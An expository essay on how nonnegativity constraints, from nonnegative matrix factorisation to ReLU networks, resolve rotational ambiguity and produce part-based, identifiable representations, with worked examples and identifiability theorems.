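# Why nonnegativity promotes disentangled, part-based representations: from nonnegative matrix factorisation to ReLU networks

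## Codes, signs and the rotation problem

Nonnegativity requires certain numbers in a model to be zero or greater. It matters in machine learning and neuroscience because it affects learned representations. A representation describes each item of data, such as a photograph or a document, by a list of numbers, and a statistical method or a neural network learns from examples how to compute the list. Nobody decides in advance what each number stands for, and often no single number stands for anything a person could name. Individual numbers more often have a meaning people can name when they cannot be negative. For example, a number may track the mouth in a picture of a face or the topic of a news story.

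The effect first drew attention in nonnegative matrix factorisation (NMF), which rebuilds a table of nonnegative data by adding up nonnegative patterns. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that chemists and remote-sensing researchers noticed in the 1990s that the patterns matched the spectra of real materials, and that NMF became famous in 1999 for splitting photographs of faces into noses, eyes and ears. The firing rates of brain cells and the outputs of neurons in many artificial networks are also nonnegative.

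Each number in the list is the activity of one unit, which may be a neuron in a network or a component in a statistical model. The activities of all units together form the code for that item. Factors are the variables behind the data, such as the position and colour of an object in a scene. A good fit to the data cannot establish whether each unit corresponds to a single factor, and we can show this in one line of algebra.

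### One product, many factorisations

Put the data in a matrix X, with one column per item and one row per measured quantity (a pixel, say). A linear model approximates X by a product of two smaller matrices:

X = WH

Each column of W holds the weights of one unit, which form the pattern that unit contributes to the data. Each column of H holds the code for one item. With two units, an item is h₁w₁ + h₂w₂, a weighted sum of the two patterns.

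Now take any invertible matrix Q and insert it, with its inverse, in the middle:

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

The new weights WQ and the new code Q⁻¹H have the same product as the old ones, so they fit the data equally well. Suppose w₁ is a picture of a mouth, w₂ is a picture of a nose, and some face is 3w₁ + w₂. The same face is also 2(w₁ + w₂) + 1(w₁ − w₂). In the first version, one unit gives the amount of mouth and the other gives the amount of nose. In the second, the units give half the sum and half the difference of those amounts. Collecting more faces will not help to choose between the two versions. Some choices of Q are harmless because they only reorder or rescale the units. Fu and colleagues therefore count a factorisation as identifiable when all solutions are the same up to reordering and rescaling.

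Neural networks have the same problem. A linear autoencoder compresses its input into a few units and then reconstructs the input from them. Kunin and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, show that it finds the right subspace but not the directions within it, because any invertible matrix can be inserted between its two layers. They prove that a penalty on the squared weights restricts this matrix to be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. The penalty can't remove this remaining freedom, which is the rotation problem proper, because orthogonal matrices preserve sums of squares. An energy cost that penalises the mean squared activity of the units also leaves this freedom when it acts alone. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, state that every common energy penalty except the squared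 one breaks rotational symmetry.

### Three older ways to fix the axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses variance to choose a rotation. Its first component points along the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component takes the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) notes that the answer is unique up to sign if those variances all differ. But the directions of greatest variance need not match the factors. Suppose two independent factors of equal variance push the data along directions 60 degrees apart. The direction of greatest variance lies midway between them, so both principal components mix the factors, one measuring their sum and the other their difference.

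Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are statistically independent. It usually begins by whitening the data, which removes all correlations and gives every direction the same variance. A rotation then remains to be found, as *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) explains. If the factors are Gaussian, the data cannot determine this rotation, because the whitened data have the same distribution however they are rotated. Statisticians have long known this as the factor rotation problem. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe a solution for non-Gaussian factors. A sum of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA looks for the rotation that makes the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible. This recovers the factors up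 to order and scale. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), the guarantee fails if two or more of the factors are Gaussian.

Sparse coding favours codes in which few units are active at once. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field minimised the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on each unit's activity. One penalty they chose was the absolute value, which gives 1 for the code (1, 0) but 1.42 for the equally long code (0.71, 0.71), so the learned axes tend to run along directions in which the data stretch out. The method also permits more units than the data have dimensions, in which case the weights are unique only under certain conditions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that enough sufficiently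 varied samples determine the weights up to relabelling and rescaling; for ten units with two active at a time, its formula gives 460 samples. However, stable weights do not ensure stable codes. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello construct a set of weight patterns for which any continuous sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different units for some inputs.

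### What a sign limit does to a rotation

The standard forms of PCA, ICA and sparse coding all allow negative activities. Forbidding negative activities is another way to fix the axes, and it can be illustrated in two dimensions.

Suppose two independent factors are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each unit carries one of them. Plotting one unit's activity against the other's gives points that fill a square in the positive quadrant, with a corner at the origin and two sides along the axes. Rotating the square 30 degrees anticlockwise about the origin moves the corner at (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.87), outside the quadrant. Rotating it clockwise moves the corner at (1, 0) below the horizontal axis. The only rotations and reflections that keep the square inside the quadrant are the one that leaves it unchanged and the one that swaps the axes, which just renames the units. Without the nonnegativity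 constraint, every rotated square would work equally well, provided the weights were rotated to match.

Mark Plumbley proved the general statement in 2002. As *Blind nonnegative source separation using biological neural networks* (Pehlevan, Mohan and Chklovskii, 2017) restates it, an orthogonal transformation of independent, nonnegative factors is nonnegative only if it reorders them, provided that each factor is "well-grounded", meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to zero with positive probability. The condition about zero is essential. If both factors ran from 1 to 2, the square would not touch the axes, and one could turn it by up to 26 degrees without any activity going negative. Adding a constant can also move a turned square back into the quadrant, but it raises the average activity, and the proof in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues,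 2022) relies on penalising that increase.

Q need not be a rotation, though, and a nonnegative code does not exclude every other kind. For example, if h₁ becomes h₁ + ½h₂ and h₂ stays the same, both activities remain nonnegative, and changing w₂ to w₂ − ½w₁ keeps the product the same. The first unit now mixes two factors. Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003) explains the problem geometrically. Nonnegative combinations of the weight patterns fill a cone, and one can always draw a wider cone around it. Ruling out the mixture therefore takes a further condition. Requiring nonnegative weights can rule it out, because w₂ − ½w₁ has negative entries wherever the mouth is present and the nose absent. Requiring the units to be uncorrelated can also rule it out, and whitening supplies this condition in Plumbley's theorem.

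### The ReLU and its symmetries

The usual way to keep activities nonnegative in a neural network is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The standard reference for its use in deep networks is *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011).

A ReLU layer leaves far less room for Q than a linear one. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, asked which invertible matrices A, applied before the activation function, have the same effect as some invertible matrix B applied after it. For a linear layer every A qualifies. For a ReLU layer only reorderings with positive rescaling do. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives a short proof, which runs as follows:

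- Suppose ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x. Feed in −1 at one unit and zero elsewhere. The right side is zero, so the matching column of A has no negative entries. Feeding in +1 then shows that A and B are equal.
- Suppose some row of A had two positive entries, p and q. Feed in −q at the unit that p multiplies and p at the unit that q multiplies. On the left that row gives −pq + pq = 0. On the right the ReLU has already deleted the −q, and the row gives pq, which is positive. The two sides disagree.
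- Each row of A therefore has exactly one positive entry, since A is invertible.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. They transformed one layer of the trained network, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell significantly more after a random rotation than after a random reordering with rescaling.

The leaky ReLU, which lets a scaled-down negative value through, has the same symmetries as the ReLU, so a network can have privileged axes without having nonnegative activities. Having so few symmetries also does not make training arrive at one solution. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, trained from a different random start. Reordering and rescaling the units at the join usually lost less than about 10 per cent accuracy, but an unrestricted linear map did clearly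 better, so the units of the two networks were not simply reordered copies of each other.

### Parts, separate factors and uniqueness

Three different claims hide in the statement that nonnegativity makes a representation interpretable.

A representation is part-based if each component covers a limited piece of the input and components are only ever added. This property mainly concerns the weights. A code is disentangled if each unit depends on at most one factor; a unit that depends on two or more is called mixed. This property concerns how the code relates to the factors that generated the data. Uniqueness, or identifiability, concerns how many other pairs of W and H would fit the data equally well.

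Uniqueness, disentanglement and part-based structure do not always occur together. The principal components of the two factors 60 degrees apart are unique, but each unit depends on both factors. A unit that tracks the overall brightness of a photograph depends on one factor, but its component covers the whole picture. A component shaped like a mouth is a part, but its activity may depend on both who is in the photograph and how the light falls. Whittington and colleagues also point out that one can replace a unit with four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight. The output stays the same (4 × ½ × ½ = 1), as do the total squared activity and the total squared weights. Every unit still follows one factor, but the solution is no longer unique.

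Donoho and Stodden's Swimmer dataset of stick figures illustrates all three claims. Its 256 images show a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions, in every combination. NMF recovered the 16 limb positions well, but "ghosts of the torso" appeared in several of them. Because every image contains the torso and exactly one position of each limb, attaching the torso to all four positions of one limb, or sharing it among the limbs in any proportion, reproduces every image exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions. Each unit still follows one limb, but the components are no longer clean parts. Swimmer also shows that parts need not be independent, since a limb in one position cannot be in another. Donoho and Stodden therefore argue that ICA does not apply to such data.

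### Where a sign limit can apply

A sign constraint can apply to the data, the weights or the activities. For data, it usually follows from what is being measured, since light intensities and word counts are never negative. For weights and activities, it is a modelling choice, and methods differ in whether they constrain the weights, the activities or both.

| Method | Data X | Weights W | Code H |
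|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | either sign | orthogonal, either sign | uncorrelated, either sign |
| ICA | either sign | either sign | independent, either sign |
| Sparse coding | either sign | either sign | few active units, either sign |
| NMF | nonnegative | nonnegative | nonnegative |
| Semi-NMF | either sign | either sign | nonnegative |
| Nonnegative ICA | either sign | either sign | independent, nonnegative |
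| ReLU layer | either sign | either sign | nonnegative |

There are several ways to enforce nonnegativity. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, start from positive matrices and multiply each entry by a nonnegative ratio, so no entry can become negative. Pehlevan and colleagues take an ordinary gradient step and then set any negative activity to zero. A ReLU outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Whittington and colleagues also use a softer constraint, a penalty proportional to max(−a, 0) for each activity a, which is zero unless a is negative. An activity can still be negative if that lowers the rest of the loss by more than the penalty adds.

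None of these devices stops a network from representing a signed quantity. Two units can represent x as a difference, with one carrying max(0, x) and the other max(0, −x). Such an ON-OFF pair is sometimes deliberate. Fleuret's lecture slides, *Deep learning / 6.2. Rectifiers*, describe an activation function that outputs both halves. Pairs can also arise unplanned, and Nelson and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders with nonnegative codes often learn a pattern together with its near opposite. Each unit in a pair depends on a single variable, so the code can count as disentangled, but neither unit is a linear function of that variable.

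## Nonnegative matrix factorisation learns parts, 1994 to 2001

NMF grew out of the study of physical mixtures. Brie, Gillis and Moussaoui, in *Non-negative matrix factorization*, trace the model to a 1960s analysis of mineral data. They credit its current form to Pentti Paatero and Unto Tapper, who called it positive matrix factorisation.

Air pollution shows why such data need a sign constraint. *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization* (Hopke, 2021) gives the example of air samples collected near a steel mill and a road full of cars burning leaded petrol, with lead, bromine and chromium measured in each sample. The cars emit lead and bromine in a fixed ratio, the mill emits chromium, and each sample is the sum of what the two sources contributed. In the equation X = WH, each column of W gives the composition of one source, and each column of H gives the amounts that the sources contributed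 to one sample. Neither can contain negative values, because a source cannot emit a negative amount of an element.

Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, looked for the nonnegative W and H that minimise

Q = Σᵢⱼ [(X − WH)ᵢⱼ / σᵢⱼ]²

where σᵢⱼ is the known uncertainty of each measurement, so that precise measurements count for more than noisy ones. The customary method was PCA followed by a rotation, which analysts chose to make the components look more like real sources. Paatero and Tapper found that often no rotation could remove all the negative entries. Their own method usually fitted the data better as well, which may seem odd for a model with an extra constraint. The reason is the weighting. As Hopke explains, PCA can rescale whole rows or columns of the data but cannot give every measurement its own weight.

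Paatero and Tapper imposed the nonnegativity constraint because of what they already knew about their sources. In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied nonnegative factorisation to photographs and encyclopedia articles, whose components were not known in advance, and argued that the constraint itself leads the method to discover parts. They reasoned that nonnegative components can be added but not subtracted, which matches the intuitive idea of assembling a whole from its parts.

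### A four-pixel example

Three images, each a row of four pixels, illustrate the idea: (1,1,0,0), with the left half lit; (0,0,1,1), with the right half lit; and (1,1,1,1), with both halves lit. Two units can reproduce all three images exactly, but PCA and NMF give those units different patterns.

If we apply PCA without first subtracting the average image, the first component is the whole picture, (1,1,1,1), which accounts for three quarters of the total squared brightness. The second is the contrast between the halves, (1,1,−1,−1), which accounts for the rest. Subtracting the average gives the same two patterns in the opposite order. NMF instead finds the two halves as separate components.

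| Image | Whole (PCA) | Contrast (PCA) | Left half (NMF) | Right half (NMF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0,1,1) | ½ | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1,1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

PCA reconstructs the left half by adding the whole picture at half strength and then adding the contrast, which brightens the left side and darkens the right side to zero. In NMF, no unit can darken a pixel. The image (1,1,0,0) has zeros in its last two pixels, so every unit active for it must have zero weight there. Likewise, every unit active for (0,0,1,1) must have zero weight at the first two pixels. A unit active for both images would have zero weight everywhere. With only two units, each image therefore gets its own unit, whose pattern must match the image up to scale.

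The constraint does not reduce accuracy here. Brie and colleagues note that if two components of any sign can reproduce a nonnegative table exactly, two nonnegative components can too. With three or more components this is not always true, and NMF may then fit less well than an unconstrained method with the same number of components.

### Updates that multiply

On real data, NMF usually finds W and H by minimising the squared error ‖X − WH‖², the sum of squared differences between the data and the reconstruction, while keeping every entry of W and H at or above zero. This problem is convex if one matrix is fixed, but not if both can change, so practical methods look for local solutions. Gillis (2014) notes in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that finding the best solution is NP-hard in general.

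Lee and Seung alternate between two updates, in which the multiplication by the ratio and the division inside it work entry by entry:

H ← H × (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W × (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

In the first update, the numerator of the ratio measures how strongly a unit's pattern overlaps the real image, and the denominator measures how strongly it overlaps the current reconstruction. If the reconstruction contains too little of the pattern, the ratio is above 1 and the unit's activity goes up.

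Suppose the two half-picture units must reconstruct the image (1,1,1,1), and the initial guess is poor, with an activity of 0.5 for the left unit and 2 for the right. The reconstruction is then (0.5, 0.5, 2, 2). Each pattern's overlap with the image is 2, but the overlaps with the reconstruction are 1 and 4. Multiplying the activities by the ratios of these overlaps, 2 and ½, makes both activities 1, which reconstructs the image exactly. One step is enough because the two patterns share no pixels, whereas overlapping patterns need many steps.

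The ratios are never negative, so neither are the entries. It is less obvious why the fit never gets worse. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, derives the rule from gradient descent, which would change H to

H + η(WᵀX − WᵀWH)

with a step size η. Only the last term can push an entry below zero. Setting η = H/(WᵀWH), separately for each entry, turns that term into −H, which cancels the H at the front and leaves the multiplicative rule. But these steps are not small, and a large step in gradient descent can overshoot and increase the error. Lee and Seung proved that theirs cannot:

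1. Hold W fixed and call the squared error for one image F(h), where h is its code. Construct a second function G(h) that equals F at the current code and is never below F anywhere else.
2. Move to the lowest point of G. The error F at the new code is at most G there, which is at most G at the old code, which equals the old error. So the error cannot have risen.
3. For G, take a bowl-shaped function with the same value and slope as F at the current code, but with a separate curvature for each unit a, equal to (WᵀWh)ₐ/hₐ at the current code. One can then minimise over each unit on its own, and the minimum is exactly the multiplicative update.
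4. It remains to check that G is never below F. The gap between them is a sum over pairs of units. Each term multiplies the overlap of the two patterns, the two current activities, and the square of the difference between the two units' proportional changes. None of these can be negative, because W and h have no negative entries.

The algorithm thus preserves nonnegativity and relies on it to be safe. The same argument applies to the second update, with W and H exchanged.

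Lee and Seung also gave updates for a second objective, the divergence Σ[X log(X/WH) − X + WH], and proved the same property for it. Minimising this divergence amounts to assuming Poisson noise, the usual model for counts. They had used an equivalent objective in the 1999 experiments but reported that squared error gave similar components, so the choice between the two has little effect on the parts learned.

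Lee and Seung wrote that repeated updates would converge to a locally optimal factorisation. Their proof shows that the error never rises, but Lin's *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* points out that, for squared error, this does not establish convergence to a local optimum. One difficulty is that multiplication cannot change an entry that is zero, even if a larger value would reduce the error. Lin modified the step so that such entries can grow again, and proved that every limit point of the new algorithm meets the standard conditions for a local minimum. On the photographs from the 1999 experiment, the modified version was slightly slower, and after 50 seconds its error was about 1 per cent above that of the original. The gap in the proof therefore seems to have mattered little in this case.

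### Faces and encyclopedia articles

For the face experiment, Lee and Seung used 2,429 frontal photographs, aligned by hand and reduced to 19 by 19 pixels. X therefore had 361 rows and 2,429 columns. They gave each method 49 components, so W and H together held about 137,000 numbers, compared with 877,000 in X.

Lee and Seung compared NMF with PCA and with vector quantisation, which represents each face by the single closest prototype, setting one unit of the code to 1 and all the others to 0. The 49 components learned by vector quantisation were all whole faces. PCA's components also covered the whole picture. Some looked like distorted faces, and many had no obvious visual meaning, because PCA rebuilds a face through complex cancellations between positive and negative contributions.

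The NMF components were small patches resembling mouths, noses and other facial features. A large share of the entries in both W and H were zero. Every component appeared in at least one face, but no face contained all of them. Gillis notes that such patterns are useful in practice because the components for the mouth or a moustache can still fit the visible part of a face in a new photograph when sunglasses hide the eyes.

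Lee and Seung judged the components by eye and gave no numerical score for how closely they matched real facial parts. The mouth and the nose each had several units, for different positions or shapes, so moving the mouth within the picture can switch activity from one unit to another. The representation is part-based, but one factor may be spread over many units.

The second experiment used word counts from 30,991 articles in the Grolier encyclopedia. Lee and Seung removed the 430 most common words, kept the next 15,276, and fitted 200 components. Each component was a list of words with nonnegative weights. One had high weights for "supreme" and "court", another for "president" and "congress", and the article on the United States Constitution combined the two.

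The word "lead" had a high weight in two components, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel", and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". NMF had separated two senses of "lead" using only information about which words occurred together.

PCA would have trouble with this pair because its components must be orthogonal, meaning that the products of their weights for each word must sum to zero. Two components that both give "lead" a positive weight can be orthogonal only if at least one of them gives some other word a negative weight. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) likewise argues that topics extracted from orthogonal vectors do not fit the ordinary notion of a topic, because they mix positive and negative entries. Vector quantisation has a different problem, since it allows each article only one topic.

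### What "only additive combinations" explains

NMF cannot use most of the patterns that PCA finds because it cannot subtract. This also helps to explain the zeros in W and H. Gillis points out that at any local minimum, each entry is either zero or at a value where a tiny change would leave the error unchanged. If a negative value would reduce the error further, the constraint stops the entry at zero, whereas in PCA it would go negative. Gillis adds that a few components have to reconstruct many images, so they should be features that many images share.

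However, a ban on subtraction alone does not rule out whole faces. Vector quantisation learns whole faces, yet it satisfies every constraint that NMF imposes. Its prototypes are averages of photographs, which have no negative pixels, and its codes contain only zeros and ones. NMF could have returned the same 49 faces with the same error, but mixtures of smaller patterns fitted better. Learning parts therefore depends as much on being able to add several components together as on the ban on subtraction.

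An earlier experiment with handwritten digits separates these two influences. In *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding*, Lee and Seung fitted 25 components to images of the digit 2 in two ways, both with nonnegative weights and activities. In the "convex" version, the activities for each image had to add up to 1, so the method could only take weighted averages of its components, and it learned templates of entire 2s. The "conic" version dropped this requirement, as NMF does, and learned strokes.

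The parts NMF learns also depend on the number of units. As Lee and Seung added components to the conic model, the strokes shrank until they became single pixels. The four-pixel pictures show why this is possible. With four units, one per pixel, NMF can reproduce any set of images perfectly without learning anything about halves. Smaller parts did not improve digit recognition. With 25 components per digit, the conic model misclassified 138 of 2,007 test images, against 111 for PCA, and it did worse with more than 50 components.

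In NMF, a part is a set of measurements that tend to rise together. Lee and Seung described this as coactivation, meaning that the pixels of a facial part become active together when the part is present. The objective doesn't refer to shape or position, so if the pixels of every face were scrambled in the same way, NMF would find the same components, scrambled. Facial parts come out as compact patches because neighbouring pixels in these photographs vary together.

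The data must also contain suitable zeros or near-zeros. Adding 1 to every pixel in the small example changes the images to (2,2,1,1), (1,1,2,2) and (2,2,2,2). The two halves still reproduce them exactly, but so do the first two images when used as components, since the third is two thirds of their sum. Both solutions are purely additive, but only the first consists of parts. Donoho and Stodden worked out conditions under which NMF must find the correct parts, and *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* reports data for which NMF's components are global.

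Even on the original faces, how closely the components resemble parts depends on more than nonnegativity. *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* (2026) fitted 49 components to the same 2,429 photographs with two nonnegative methods. Both allow only additive combinations, but they differ in how far apart they push the component patterns. The method that pushed them further apart produced much sparser patterns, which included several distinct versions of eyes and noses and looked more like facial parts.

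Local patterns can also arise without the sign constraint. Lee and Seung discussed two ways to apply ICA to faces. Making the activities independent gives patterns that cover the whole face, which they attributed to facial parts tending to occur together. Making the patterns independent gives local ones, but each face then needs all of them, in combinations that cancel. In their comparison, only NMF gave both sparse patterns and sparse codes.

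### The limits Lee and Seung set, and their remark about the brain

Lee and Seung thought NMF might fail to find parts in images of objects seen from very different viewpoints, or of highly articulated objects, meaning those with many moving joints. This is because each component is a fixed pattern of pixels, and a chair leg covers different pixels when the camera moves. They thought such cases would probably need models with several layers of hidden units. Nonnegativity might help those models learn parts, but they explicitly declined to claim that it would be enough on its own. They also noted that NMF does not learn how parts relate to one another, such as that a nose belongs above a mouth.

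Neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and a synapse, the connection between two neurons, generally stays either excitatory or inhibitory. Lee and Seung ended by proposing that these one-sided limits may be important for developing sparse, part-based representations in perception.

A network that computes an NMF code needs inhibitory connections, because several units may be able to account for the same pixels and something has to stop them all from responding at full strength. In the network that Lee and Seung had described for the conic model, one group of neurons uses inhibitory connections to subtract the current reconstruction from the input, and the difference drives the coding units. Each coding unit applies a ReLU to its input, which keeps its activity nonnegative. The 1999 experiments involved no recordings from neurons, so the link to the brain remained a hypothesis.

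## When factorisation finds the true parts, 2001 to 2026

Lee and Seung's result did not hold for every collection of faces. In *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation* (2001), Li, Hou and colleagues applied NMF to the ORL database, whose photographs are less well aligned than Lee and Seung's, and got components that covered whole faces. Patrik Hoyer repeated the experiment for *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004) and got the same kind of components. Li and colleagues mainly blamed the alignment, which fits Lee and Seung's warning about objects seen from different viewpoints.

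Hoyer also reported that NMF failed on patches of natural scenes. He split each patch into two nonnegative channels, one for areas brighter than their surroundings and one for darker areas, roughly as the retina does. NMF represented these patches with round blobs, whereas the early visual system uses oriented edges and lines.

### Setting the sparseness by hand

Li and colleagues proposed a variant called local NMF, which does extract local features from the ORL faces. According to Hoyer, it still fails to find oriented edges in natural scenes, and its user cannot set how sparse the result should be. His own method makes sparseness an explicit setting. For a list x of n numbers, he defined

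sparseness(x) = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

Sparseness is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 0 if all entries have the same size. In an image of 361 pixels, like those in the 1999 experiment, a component with 21 equally bright pixels and the rest at zero has a sparseness of about 0.8, while one with 237 such pixels has a sparseness of about 0.2.

The user can fix the sparseness of the components, of each unit's activity across the images, or of both. After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces the constrained list with the nearest nonnegative list that has the required sparseness. Hoyer's results depended on both the value and where he applied it:

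| Data | Sparseness setting | Components found |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Seung's faces | components at 0.8 | local, much like plain NMF |
| Lee and Seung's faces | components at 0.2 | global |
| Lee and Seung's faces | activities at 0.8 | whole faces |
| ORL faces | components from 0.5 to 0.75 | global at first, then local |
| Natural scenes | activities at 0.85 | oriented edges and lines |

A unit that is active in few images has to reconstruct more of each one, so it tends to represent a complete face, as in the third row. This may be surprising, since sparse codes often go together with parts. Hoyer found that the ORL result did not depend much on the exact sparseness value, but the user still has to decide that the components should be sparse.

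### Several cones around the same data

Nonnegativity may leave several exact solutions, so a sparseness setting can decide which one the factorisation finds. For example, halving two of the four-pixel pictures that had no dark pixels, (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2), gives (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). Two units can reproduce these dimmer pictures exactly with either the half-pictures (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) or the dimmer pictures themselves as components.

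Donoho and Stodden explained such cases with cones. One axis shows the brightness of an image's left half and the other shows that of its right half, so the images lie at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Each component defines a ray from the origin. Every image must lie between the two rays because the activities are nonnegative, and both rays must stay inside the positive quadrant because the weights are nonnegative. Rays along the axes give the half-pictures, and rays further in can pass through the images themselves. Each ray can also lie anywhere between an axis and the nearest image, so there are infinitely many solutions. The half-pictures have a sparseness of 0.59 on Hoyer's measure and the images 0.10, so fixing the components' sparseness at either value selects the matching pair.

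With more pixels and more units, the quadrant becomes the positive orthant, the set of all lists without negative entries. Factorising the data means finding a cone that has one edge per unit, contains every image and stays within the orthant. The solution is unique when only one such cone exists.

A nonnegative factorisation can be unique only if its factors contain zeros. In *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis and Rajkó (2022) give a short proof of a more specific condition that several researchers had found independently. If a factorisation is unique, the set of images in which one unit is active cannot contain the whole set for another unit, and the same holds for the sets of pixels that two components cover. Suppose unit 1 is active wherever unit 2 is. Subtracting a small enough multiple of unit 2's activity from unit 1's makes nothing negative, and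 adding the same multiple of component 1 to component 2 restores the reconstruction. The result is a different factorisation of the same data, so the original was not unique.

In the example, the left-half unit has activities (1, 0.5) for the two images and the right-half unit has (0.5, 1). Subtracting half of the right unit's activities from the left unit's leaves (0.75, 0). Adding half of the left component to the right one gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1). The new solution still fits exactly, but its components are a half-picture and a complete image.

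Gillis and Rajkó note that for two units this necessary condition is also sufficient, so the factorisation is unique exactly when each unit is active in some image where the other is inactive, and each component covers some pixel that the other leaves dark. The half-pictures meet the requirement on pixels but not the one on images, because both units are active in both images. Adding one image with a dark left half and one with a dark right half would make the half-pictures the only solution.

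### Marker pixels and complete sampling

With more units, avoiding such overlaps is no longer enough. Donoho and Stodden looked for a sufficient condition in images built from parts that can each take several positions. They required three things:

- Every image is a nonnegative sum of parts in particular positions.
- Each part in each position has a marker pixel, which no other part or position lights up. They called this separability.
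- The collection contains every combination of positions, which they called complete factorial sampling.

Their theorem states that, with one unit for each position of each part, only one cone in the space spanned by the true components contains the data and lies inside the orthant, so NMF must recover the parts. No image has to show a part on its own. The parts can overlap outside their marker pixels, and the complete sampling includes, for each position, images in which it is absent.

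Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, found an exception when each part has only two positions. Two such parts give four images and need four units, so NMF can return the images themselves as components. With three positions each, there are nine images but only six units. A component that combines one position from each part can help build only one image, and it follows by counting that six units can cover all nine images only if each unit contains a single position.

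The published proof has a gap, so it does not rule out the exception. In the example with four images, the proof needs three linearly independent combinations of the images that lack a given position, but only two images lack it. The same step fails for the Swimmer stick figures, where the proof needs 15 independent combinations but all 256 images together span only 13 dimensions. The evidence that NMF finds the limbs in Swimmer is therefore experimental.

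Swimmer also breaks the rules because its torso never changes, as Donoho and Stodden acknowledged. Pan and Doshi-Velez found all the solutions for a smaller case with two parts, three positions each and one constant pixel. The solutions differ only in a single number, t. Every position of one part includes the constant pixel at strength t, and every position of the other includes it at strength 1 − t. Deleting the constant pixel before factorising makes the solution unique.

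This ambiguity differs from the rotation problem, in which inserting a matrix Q and its inverse between W and H changes the components but not the space they span. Moving the torso from one limb to another changes that space, so no Q connects the two solutions. This ambiguity can arise because the data have fewer dimensions than the model has units, 13 against 16 in Swimmer. Most later theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the two numbers are equal.

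### The sufficiently scattered condition

Later authors apply separability to either factor, since transposing the data swaps the roles of W and H. For the codes, it means that each unit is the only active one in at least one item. Remote-sensing researchers call such items pure pixels, because each contains a single material. Text analysts usually apply separability to the words instead, and look for anchor words, each of which occurs in only one topic.

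Separable codes make the computation easy because the components are already among the data. Fu and colleagues describe the successive projection algorithm, which finds them one at a time. Suppose the activities in each code sum to 1, so that every item is a weighted average of the components. An average cannot be longer than the longest component, so the longest data column must be a component. The algorithm selects that column, removes its direction from all the data, and repeats until it has enough components. However, an early mistake affects every later step, and many datasets have no items made of a single component.

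In 2014, Huang and colleagues replaced separability with a weaker requirement, the sufficiently scattered condition. We can draw both conditions for three units. If we rescale each code so that its activities sum to 1, it becomes a point in a triangle. Only one unit is active at each corner, and one unit is inactive along each side. Separability requires a code at every corner, while the new condition requires the codes to surround the triangle's inscribed circle, which touches each side at its midpoint.

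For r units, let C be the set of lists h that satisfy

h₁ + … + hᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) · √(h₁² + … + hᵣ²)

This set is a round cone that just touches every face of the orthant, often called the ice-cream cone. As Fu and colleagues define it, H is sufficiently scattered if:

1. Every list in C is a nonnegative combination of codes in the data.
2. No rotated or reflected copy of the orthant contains all the codes, apart from the orthant itself.

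An example that Pan and Doshi-Velez take from Laurberg and colleagues shows why the rule about rotated copies is needed. The six codes are (1, ½, 0) and its five reorderings. In the triangle, they sit one third and two thirds of the way along each side and form a regular hexagon that surrounds the circle. But the same triangle turned upside down also encloses the hexagon. If the six rows of W are the same six lists, both triangles give exact nonnegative factorisations.

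If each ½ is changed to ¼, the points move towards the corners, the hexagon sticks out of the upside-down triangle, and both parts of the condition hold. Huang and colleagues proved that the factorisation is unique if the columns of H and the rows of W are both sufficiently scattered, so only the original triangle remains. Fu and colleagues explain the idea behind the theorem. If Q turns or enlarges the region the codes occupy, some activity becomes negative. If Q shrinks it, the inverse enlarges the corresponding region for W, and some weight becomes negative.

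The example with ¼ also shows that a factorisation can be unique when every entry of X is positive. Donoho and Stodden concluded that it could not be, because one can always narrow the orthant slightly and still enclose strictly positive data. Their argument works when there are as many units as pixels, but here there are three units and six pixels. The zeros have to be in W and H, and two factors with many zeros can have a product with none.

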